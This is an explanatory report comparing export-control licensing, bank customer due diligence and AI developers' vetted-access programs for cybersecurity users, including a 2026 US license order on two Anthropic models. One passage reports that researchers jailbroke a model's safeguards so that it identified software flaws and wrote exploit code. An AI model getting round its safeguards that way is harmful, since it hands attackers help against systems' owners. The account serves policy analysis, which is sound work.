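# Export-control end-use checks and bank know-your-customer rules as precedents for vetting AI customers

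## What export controls, bank customer checks and AI access vetting each try to prevent

Customer vetting means finding out who a customer is and what they want a product for before supplying something that could do serious harm if misused. Governments vet the foreign buyers of sensitive exports such as radars and advanced computer chips. Banks vet the people and companies that open accounts. More recently, AI developers have started to vet some of their customers, because the strongest models can help with both harmless work and dangerous work, such as breaking into computer networks or handling pathogens.

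Export controls are meant to keep weapons, and the goods and knowledge used to make them, away from hostile armed forces and terrorists. Bank checks are meant to stop criminals from hiding and spending their profits. AI vetting is meant to stop a model from giving an attacker the help it would give a security engineer or a biologist. In all three cases, the supplier has to judge a stranger's intentions, often from documents the stranger provides, and people with bad intentions have a strong incentive to hide them.

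### Export controls

Many controlled exports are "dual-use", which *Part 730* defines as having civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Part 730 introduces the Export Administration Regulations, the rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices such exports. Radar, for example, can guide airliners or missiles. Banning its export would deprive airlines of it, but unrestricted trade would let missile builders buy it too, so the government looks at who is buying.

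It does so through the export license, which is official permission to send particular items to a particular recipient. Most exports need no license. Many items are not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of controlled goods, software and technology, and many of those on it need a license only for certain countries. An export can also need a license because of its end user (the person or organization that finally uses the item) or its end use (the purpose the end user has for it). Exports to an embargoed country such as Cuba nearly always need a license. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which controlled exports need a license. It seldom grants these licenses now. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, it issued 16 new licenses for companies on the list in the last three quarters of 2025.

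US export controls cover information as well as physical goods. Sending non-public technical data abroad electronically counts as an export, and so does showing or explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in an oral briefing. Export officials were therefore trying to control knowledge, which nobody can seize at a border, long before the question of AI models arose. The rules also still apply to many items after they leave the country, so a foreign buyer may need US permission to resell them to a third country.

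*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) dates the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the president control exports of military equipment. Congress kept the controls after the war, at first mainly to stop foreign demand from driving up prices at home, and in 1949 adapted them for the Cold War. That same year, the United States and its allies set up a committee to coordinate their embargo lists, since a buyer refused by one country could otherwise turn to another. Several groups of supplier countries now coordinate controls on nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology. The current legal basis for dual-use controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no expiration date.

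A single export sale can involve several parties. Suppose an American company sells a weather radar for a foreign airport. The company applies for the license, so it is the applicant and ordinarily also the exporter. On the BIS application form, the airport's purchasing firm, which signs the contract, is the purchaser; the freight company that carries the radar is the intermediate consignee; the building contractor that receives it is the ultimate consignee; and the airport, which runs it, is the end user. A freight forwarder or other intermediary cannot count as the end user, so the applicant cannot simply name whoever takes delivery, though the answer given may still be false. *Diversion* occurs when a lawfully supplied item passes to an unapproved user or use, and any of the parties along the way may be responsible.

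*Export Controls* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes how BIS decides on applications with other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review each application, and each agency makes its own recommendation to approve it, deny it or return it without action. If they disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process before BIS records the final decision. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, in 62 days on average.

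BIS has separate licensing and enforcement arms, though their work overlaps. Export Administration writes the rules and issues licenses. Export Enforcement investigates violations, and its special agents have law enforcement authority. GAO counted 218 funded positions in licensing and 247 in enforcement in fiscal year 2024. That is roughly 140 applications a year for each licensing position, and not everyone in those positions reviews applications. Commerce OIG's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) explains that one enforcement office also helps decide license applications and runs the end-use checks. In an end-use check, US officials visit a foreign party to confirm that it is genuine and uses the export as declared. Officials call the visit a pre-license check if it happens before shipment and a post-shipment verification if it happens after.

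Arms exports go through the State Department instead. Its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls licenses items on the US Munitions List under its own regulations and monitors their end use through a program called Blue Lantern. Companies must register with the directorate and pay a fee every year before they can apply for a license or agreement. In fiscal year 2025, the directorate authorized licenses and agreements for private sales worth $226.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026). The Treasury Department administers economic sanctions, which can forbid a sale that the other two departments would allow.

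### Bank customer checks

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of a crime as lawful income. A drug trafficker might mix cash with a restaurant's takings, then move the total through the accounts of several companies so that it looks like ordinary business profit. Most of those steps need a bank, so governments have made banks check their customers.

"Know your customer" (KYC) is the general duty to establish who a customer is and what they want the service for. Its legal form in finance is customer due diligence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard. It adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). They cover money laundering, the financing of terrorism and the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and in this last area the bank rules target some of the same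 people as the export rules. Each country has to implement the Recommendations through its own law, adapted to its circumstances, because they do not bind banks directly.

In the United States that law is the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes regulations under it. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* lists four duties. A bank must have written procedures to:

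1. identify its customers and verify their identity;
2. identify and verify the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts;
3. understand the nature and purpose of the customer relationship, so as to build a risk profile of the customer;
4. monitor the relationship, report suspicious transactions, and update customer information according to risk.

A beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a company. The second duty exists because a *shell company*, which is registered but does little or no business, can open an account in its own name while its owner stays hidden. The third duty supports the fourth by giving the bank a baseline for comparison. For example, a bank that expects a bakery to deposit a few thousand dollars a week can notice when the bakery starts receiving wires from abroad.

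These duties fall on banks, credit unions, mutual funds, securities brokers and certain futures firms. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) explain that each must also have internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer and staff training. The government writes the rules and supervises the institutions, whose own staff check the customers.

The four American duties closely follow the FATF standard, including its requirement to verify identity from "reliable, independent source documents, data or information", as worded in CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, a reprint by the task force's Caribbean counterpart. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) contains the same four duties and spells out several more, including a check of customers and owners against sanctions lists. American banks must also obey sanctions, but under separate rules. The regulation will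 apply to most of the businesses it covers from July 10, 2027. It will bind them directly, whereas until now the EU has worked mainly through directives, which each member state writes into its own law. EU lawmakers concluded that three decades of this approach had left the rules uneven from country to country. The regulation also covers businesses other than banks, such as crypto-asset firms, crowdfunding platforms and dealers in precious metals.

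### Access to AI models

Customers can reach an AI model in several main ways, and the developer learns something different about them in each. The most familiar is an app or website, where an account may require little more than an email address and a payment card. Businesses more often use a programming interface, or API, which connects their own software to the model. The developer then knows the business, but not necessarily the people who use its software. A third way is to rent the model through a cloud platform, a company that sells computing power and access to other firms' models. The platform holds the contract and billing records, and acts as an intermediary, like a distributor in the export trade.

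The fourth way is to download the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model and are adjusted during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and alter it. The developer cannot see this use or stop it by closing an account.

Developers who keep their weights to themselves also train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions or answers. But people with opposite intentions can make the same request. A hospital's security tester and an intruder might both ask whether a flaw in the hospital's software would let someone in, and a vaccine researcher and a terrorist might both ask about the properties of a virus. This is the dual-use problem again, except that the item is an answer. Safeguards strict enough to stop the intruder will often stop the tester too, so people who defend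 computers or study disease lose a tool that attackers may find elsewhere.

One solution is to apply the strict safeguards to everyone by default and relax them for customers who pass a check. Anthropic and OpenAI both have programs of this kind. *Vetted access* means access to a model, or to relaxed safeguards, that a developer gives only to customers who pass a check. The developer then asks much the same questions as a licensing officer or a bank, but has far less experience doing so.

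### The common sequence

The three systems use different terms but follow roughly the same six steps: identify the customer, screen the name, judge the purpose, approve or refuse, watch what happens, and respond if something looks wrong.

Under the EU regulation, a bank must normally verify who the customer and the beneficial owners are before the relationship begins. It screens them against sanctions lists. It must also make sure it understands the purpose of the relationship, where necessary by asking about the expected amounts, the source and destination of the funds and the customer's line of business. A bank that cannot complete these checks must turn the customer away. Once the account is open, the bank compares the transactions with what it knows about the customer. If it can no longer meet its duties, it must end the relationship and consider sending the authorities a report. The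 US equivalent is the suspicious activity report, in which a bank confidentially reports activity it suspects is criminal.

In export control, the license application identifies the parties to the transaction. BIS screens them against its internal watch lists, and the reviewing departments weigh the stated end use. Approval takes the form of a license. Monitoring is harder than in a bank because the goods are in another country, and a government has to send someone there to check on them. Responses range from a warning letter to prosecution.

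An AI developer that hosts its own model is closer to the bank. Every request passes through its computers, so it can in principle see how the customer uses the model, and can cut the customer off within minutes. But a bank looks at payments, which have an amount, a sender and a recipient, while the harm in a request to a model depends on what the words mean and what the reader goes on to do. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can no longer see how the model is used or cut customers off. It is then worse placed than the radar exporter, since it may not know who has a copy.

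### Two ways to be wrong

A supplier using any check of this kind makes two sorts of mistake. It approves some customers it should have refused (false acceptances) and refuses some it should have approved (false refusals).

Suppose 1,000 customers apply and 20 of them mean harm. The check stops 90 percent of the harmful applicants but also mistakenly stops 5 percent of the legitimate ones. It catches 18 of the 20 harmful applicants and lets 2 through (false acceptances). It also turns away 49 of the 980 legitimate applicants (false refusals). Although the check sounds accurate, nearly three-quarters of the 67 people it refuses are legitimate. This happens because legitimate applicants far outnumber harmful ones, so 5 percent of the legitimate group is more people than 90 percent of the harmful group.

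If the supplier tightens the check so that it stops 95 percent of the harmful applicants and 10 percent of the legitimate ones, one harmful customer gets through instead of two, and false refusals rise from 49 to 98. This is worthwhile only if one false acceptance does more damage than 49 false refusals. That is probably not true of a bank account that might launder a few thousand dollars, but it may well be true of a model that could help somebody spread a disease. Even then, the 49 extra people refused would include some of the researchers for whom the developer relaxed the safeguards in the first place.

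In practice, nobody knows these numbers so exactly. Suppliers tend to hear about false refusals sooner than false acceptances, because a refused customer can complain while a successful impostor keeps quiet.

The harm from wrongly accepting a customer depends partly on whether it can be undone. Officers can sometimes stop goods in time, and BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal year 2025. Authorities can freeze a bank account and may recover some of the money. An AI developer can act faster than either by closing the customer's account, but it cannot take back an answer the customer has already read.

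| | Sensitive exports | Bank accounts | AI models with hazardous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system controls | Goods, software and technology with military or other dangerous uses | Use of accounts and payments | Use of a model, or of a model with relaxed safeguards |
| Who checks | The exporter first; then BIS and other departments if the export needs a license (the State Department for arms) | The bank, under government rules and supervision | The developer, sometimes together with a cloud platform |
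| When | Before shipment, and for some shipments again after arrival | Before the account opens and for as long as it stays open | Before access, and during use if the developer or a platform hosts the model |
| At whose cost | Taxpayers fund the government's review; exporters pay for their own compliance, and arms exporters also pay registration fees | The bank, which can pass the cost on to customers | The developer, which can pass the cost on to customers |
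| Whether anyone can recover the thing supplied | Goods sometimes, mostly before they leave the country; knowledge never | Money sometimes, if the authorities freeze it in time | Access to a hosted model, at once; answers already given and downloaded weights, never |

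## How access to restricted AI models is vetted in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both run vetted-access programs for people who work in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for wide release. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI wanted many more defenders to have such tools, and added tiers to its program so that customers who passed stricter checks could use more powerful ones. By October Anthropic's program also had tiers.

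Both companies designed these checks themselves. The US government imposed a very different one in June, when it required an export license before any foreign national could use two of Anthropic's models.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Most security work needs no special permission. Any customer can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, patch known flaws or sort through security alerts. For other requests, the company's filters, smaller AI systems called *classifiers*, may block people who analyze malware for a living or need to confirm that an intruder could exploit a flaw. These people can ask Anthropic to relax its cyber safeguards through its *Cyber Verification Program*.

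Until October 2026 the program had one level of access. It now has three, which all cover the same recent Claude models, including the Mythos models, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards. One is named after the *red team*, a group that an organization allows to attack its systems so that it can find the weak points before real intruders do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
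|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming and ranking software flaws | Authorized test attacks, including writing attack tools and exploits | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
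| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval in one field does not change the safeguards in others, so a power-grid tester with Specialized Access gets no extra help with biology.

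An organization applies once, through an administrator of its account. The administrator gives its legal name, address and registration number, shows a physical government photo ID, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. The application also describes the team's security work and how it will use Claude. Banks ask for much the same information, but Anthropic's published checklist does not mention the people who own the company.

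Anthropic asks Defense Access applicants for little beyond this and some basic security precautions, but Red Team Access requires outside evidence. A penetration-testing firm, which attacks clients' systems under contract, can show a professional accreditation, full membership of an international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

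A company with its own red team must prove that it takes security seriously in general, for example with a current security certificate or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. It must also name the team's leader, provide some evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

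Much of this evidence comes from bodies that had their own reasons to examine the applicant. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The international banking standard likewise calls for reliable, independent sources. The check is probably weakest for small firms. Registering a company and putting up a website cost little, so the check relies heavily on the testers' certificates and the document from a client, which is hard to verify if redacted.

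Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what work Red Team Access does not let them do. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. Anthropic says it reviews each application in depth with the US government, but it does not name the agency or say whether officials can veto an applicant.

Anthropic sets security conditions for each tier to keep thieves from using approved customers' logins. Defense customers must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They must also replace their API keys, the strings of characters that identify a customer's software to the model, at least every seven days, because anyone who copies a key can pose as the customer. From December 15, 2026, Defense customers must use phishing-resistant authentication and can no longer use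 long-lived keys. The two higher tiers also require background checks, devices controlled by the organization, and limits on outgoing network traffic.

Applicants "attest" to, or declare, these precautions. Anthropic can enforce some of them itself. In its console for API customers, a workspace with the wrong key settings stays inactive, and an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses the special access everywhere until it is back within the limit. Anthropic largely has to trust a company's statement that it ran background checks on its staff, as a licensing officer has to trust a buyer's statement until somebody visits.

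Customers in the program must normally let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Some organizations have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's strongest models, and they can use the program for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so for now only exempt organizations can use the program there. The check before approval matters more for exempt organizations, because Anthropic will have less of a record to examine afterwards.

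The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed the main grounds for refusal. An organization might fail because its main business was not defensive, or because Anthropic could not confirm who it was and what it did. Anthropic also considered the customer's legal and regulatory environment, the risk that someone would divert the model's capabilities, and the risk of *compelled access*, in which an authority forces a customer to share its access. For example, a government might order a software company on its territory to do this. An honest company can fail on this ground because of where it operates, much as an exporter may need a license because of the destination country alone.

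Anthropic was also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence agencies or police, because it saw a higher risk that their capabilities would be passed on or repurposed. Members of Project Glasswing, the invitation-only program through which Anthropic had been distributing Mythos, were to move into the Specialized tier without new approval for current models. By early December Anthropic had removed the grounds for refusal from the page, so applicants now get less explanation in advance.

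Before the October revision, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to turn down some eligible ones by mistake. A refused applicant can now try again after seven days and keeps any lower tier it has obtained. A mistaken refusal therefore does less harm to a genuine firm, which can return with better evidence, but an impostor also gets another attempt.

### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI's program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a set of security products named Daybreak. OpenAI offers two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware, responding to incidents and validating patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. With a few exceptions, Red is available only to organizations.

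OpenAI ties approval to particular models more closely than Anthropic does. Blue approval reduces refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red approval. All Red organizations are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialized security model, while its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. A customer approved for one model therefore has to qualify again for a stronger one. This is sensible if wrongly approving a customer does more harm when the model is more capable, but it also means more reviews and more waiting for legitimate users.

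OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, their security expertise and the work they want to do. It weighs their identity, risk and intended use, as well as their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Banks do not apply that last criterion to depositors. OpenAI can reject a genuine, harmless applicant because it sees little public benefit in giving them access. Paying for other OpenAI products does not guarantee approval. These criteria are much vaguer than Anthropic's list of acceptable evidence, so it is harder for honest applicants to know what to prepare and for dishonest ones to know what to fake.

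Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and live in a region where the program is available. OpenAI also requires them to pass an identity check and to log in with extra protections, including a physical security key (a small device that proves its holder is present). A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because it is easier to copy. Users who already had access had until October 1, 2026, to comply. Anyone who later stops meeting these requirements can lose approval and has to pass the identity check again.

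OpenAI uses the identity check behind Daybreak for many of its other products. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, along with official documents and proof that the person applying may act for it. OpenAI may compare these with government registers and screen the business for compliance risks. People verifying their identity need an original ID and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization.

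These checks can wrongly reject or wrongly approve applicants. A blurry photograph or a mismatched name may cause a genuine application to fail, and OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or explain it in detail. OpenAI has also withdrawn access from some individual Blue users after correcting what it called "a technical issue in our verification process". It apologized and told them to apply again under the current requirements. OpenAI did not say whether any of these users should have been refused, but the fault was serious enough that it stopped relying on their approvals.

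Even after approval, reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding tool, the user then has to turn them on too. Approval does not exempt a customer from data retention. Organizations using GPT-6 Cyber can connect only from internet addresses they have registered, which makes a stolen key less useful elsewhere. Both companies also restrict approved customers from passing their access on to others.

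### The license order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had the strictest safeguards Anthropic had ever used and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by then, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

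Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had signed an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that a particular export now requires a license. These letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular parties in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it shut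 out every foreign national.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a *jailbreak*). They had used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered. According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

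Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company tried eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but the claim is specific and others could test it, whereas the government never published its evidence.

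Anthropic could not obey the order as written because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Email addresses, payment cards and driver's licenses do not establish citizenship, although both Anthropic and OpenAI accept a driver's license as identification for their security programs. The order's definition of a foreign national excluded lawful permanent residents, so Anthropic would also have needed to know people's immigration status. It also could not identify everyone who reached Claude through another business's software. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone, which made every American user a false refusal in the terms used earlier.

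The government began to relent on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for organizations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. The annex worked like the Entity List in reverse, because everyone foreign needed a license unless the exemption covered them. Since the exemption included foreign employees, Anthropic could approve an organization without checking each employee's nationality.

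Fable 5 stayed off. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time, and two smaller models in the series. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had individually approved each of about 20 partners. OpenAI's wording confirms only that it shared the list, not how much power officials had over it. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders as well as attackers.

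On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, again citing a BIS evaluation of diversion risks, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to DW. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement if the company broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

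This outcome had little to do with better customer checks, and Anthropic announced no new way of establishing nationality. It had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. The government's rule had restricted who could use the model, but the remedy changed what the model would do for every user. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

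### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The order raised the legal question of whether Anthropic exports anything when a person in Canada asks Claude a question and receives an answer. Nobody had needed to settle this before.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both provisions cover exports and transfers of controlled items, so Commerce had to treat the model as a controlled item and access to it as an export.

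There is a respectable argument for applying export controls to frontier AI models. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, described a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability that export controls exist to govern. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States already counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If officials may stop an engineer from explaining a missile component to a foreign visitor, it seems odd that they could not stop an AI model from giving an equally dangerous explanation.

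Critics reply that a user receives only the model's answers. The rules treat technology as exported when someone *releases* it, and a Claude user never sees the model's weights, source code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cited a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also told companies, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

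The government could point to *distillation*, in which someone trains a model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough replies can reproduce much of a model, giving access may amount to releasing the technology bit by bit. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of software that a computer runs, even though people can similarly sometimes work backwards from it to recover the source code that programmers write. It would be strange to treat laborious copying as a release for AI models when the rules do not do so for ordinary programs.

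Rozenshtein suggested a different argument, based on the rules' definition of technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be technology, and the model has plainly released it to the user. This argument avoids the problem of hidden weights. However, it supports controlling only particular dangerous answers, and Commerce had restricted all foreign use of two models, including harmless uses such as writing birthday poems. To justify that, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, so the legal question again depends on the disagreement over the jailbreak.

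Commerce relied on a military intelligence provision that concerns particular countries, yet the license requirement applied to nationals of every country, including close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for using that provision to cover every foreign person.

Under the published rules, the critics have the better case on ordinary remote users. The government's case is much stronger on the weights, which are the model itself. Giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release of technology. But restricting that access would have affected only some of Anthropic's staff, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it could have barred some of the researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

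No court has decided whether Commerce had the power to impose the controls. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would face the same uncertainty.

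### Identifying the customers of cloud computing

The advisory opinions on remote access matter for computing power as well as for models. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced American chip may be able to rent time on one in a data center in another country. Some officials regard this as a loophole. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* objected that closing it would depart from longstanding policy, because the law covers exports of goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out a computer keeps it.

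Another approach, borrowed from banking, was to make cloud companies identify their customers. Training an advanced model takes an enormous amount of computing, which many developers rent, so these companies are well placed to notice who is attempting it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers whose computing use passed a high threshold, keep records on those customers and report the risky ones. The government would have to keep revising the threshold as technology changed.

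Egan and Heim saw two advantages over controlling chip sales. A cloud company can limit how much computing a customer uses and suspend the service at any moment, whereas a government that blocks a sale has to decide everything in advance. The scheme would also leave small customers alone, since a student's project would fall far below the threshold. A customer might evade the scheme by dividing its work among several providers, or by renting from a company in a country with no such rule, so Egan and Heim wanted other governments to adopt compatible schemes. A threshold based on training would also do little about people who only use a finished model, which can take far less computing.

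In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers to launch attacks. President Biden extended the effort to AI in October 2023, with an order that also called for reports when foreigners used American cloud services to train large models that could aid cyberattacks.

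In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. American cloud companies would have had to keep a written customer identification program, establish which customers and beneficial owners were foreign, and verify their identities. They would have had to collect information including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services ran similar programs. Like the bank rules, the proposal relied on private companies to do the checking, but it went further on AI by requiring them to report a customer's training run to the government even when nothing looked criminal.

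The rule was still a nonbinding proposal when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back, removing the original basis for the reports on training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so a presidential instruction still supported the narrower duty to identify foreign customers.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access to items under its export controls, and it was still pending on June 30, when Mayer Brown wrote about the Anthropic letters. Although it is not itself a know-your-customer law, controls of this kind would push cloud companies toward identity checks, because a company cannot apply a license requirement that depends on who the user is without identifying the user. Critics of the June order also cite the bill, arguing that Congress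 would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had.

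## Establishing who the customer is and who owns it

Every later check depends on knowing who the customer is. Comparing a name with a sanctions list is useless if the name belongs to somebody else. For an individual, a bank has to confirm that the person exists and that the applicant is that person. For a company, it also has to identify the people who own it. Identifying owners is harder, and some of the worst failures in banking began at that step.

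### Verifying a person

When an individual opens an account, an American bank collects their name, date of birth, address and identification number, which is usually a Social Security number. It must then check enough of these details to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can examine a document such as a passport, compare the details with a credit bureau's records or another database, or do both.

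The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards for the federal government, divides identity checking into three steps. Suppose an applicant tells a bank she is Ann Baker. The bank first works out which of the country's many Ann Bakers she claims to be. It then confirms that her documents are genuine and that her details match reliable records. Finally, it confirms that she is the Ann Baker in those records and not someone else holding her documents. Online, the last step often uses a selfie, which software compares with the photograph on the document. The software may also ask her to turn her head to show that a live person is in front of the camera.

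NIST also defines three levels of assurance so that organizations can match the effort to the risk. The lowest requires some evidence of identity and a comparison with trustworthy records. The middle level requires stronger evidence and a firmer link between that evidence and the applicant. The highest requires a trained staff member to deal with the applicant at a supervised site and record a biometric, such as a fingerprint. A check completed at home with a driver's license and a phone can reach at most the middle level.

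Impostors may use forged, borrowed or synthetic identities. A forged identity uses a fabricated or altered document. A borrowed identity belongs to a real person, who may be a theft victim or a willing accomplice. A synthetic identity mixes real and invented details, such as one person's Social Security number and a made-up name. A database comparison can expose a wholly invented person, but not a thief who knows the victim's correct details. A selfie can stop the thief if the software can tell a real face from a fake one. Neither check stops a willing accomplice, whose passport is genuine and whose face matches it.

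FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the reports that financial institutions filed in 2021 to some abuse of identity. These identity-related reports made up 42 percent of the total and described $212 billion in suspicious activity, and 69 percent of them involved someone impersonating another person. They record suspicions rather than proven crimes, and the dollar figure is not a total of losses. The Federal Trade Commission received over 1.1 million reports of identity theft in 2024. In November of that year, FinCEN warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated images to get through online identity checks. None of these figures shows how often identity checks fail.

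### Verifying a company

Most of a company's documents come from the registry where it was incorporated. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) list what the FATF standard requires: proof that the company exists, such as a certificate of incorporation; its by-laws; its registered address; and proof of the beneficial owner's identity, usually a verified copy of a passport. A bank also wants to know who the directors are and whether the person opening the account is authorized to act for the company.

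Most of these documents prove only that the company exists. Many shell companies appoint a nominee director, a professional stand-in who may hold the same post in hundreds of companies. Findley and colleagues point out that a nominee can do this without knowing what those companies do or who owns them. A bank that checks the nominee's passport, however carefully, therefore still hasn't identified the owner.

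American rules do little to prevent this mistake. The person who opens the account tells the bank who owns the company, and the bank may rely on the answer unless it knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on it. If that person names Ann Baker as an owner, the bank must verify that she is Ann Baker, but it doesn't have to verify that she owns the company.

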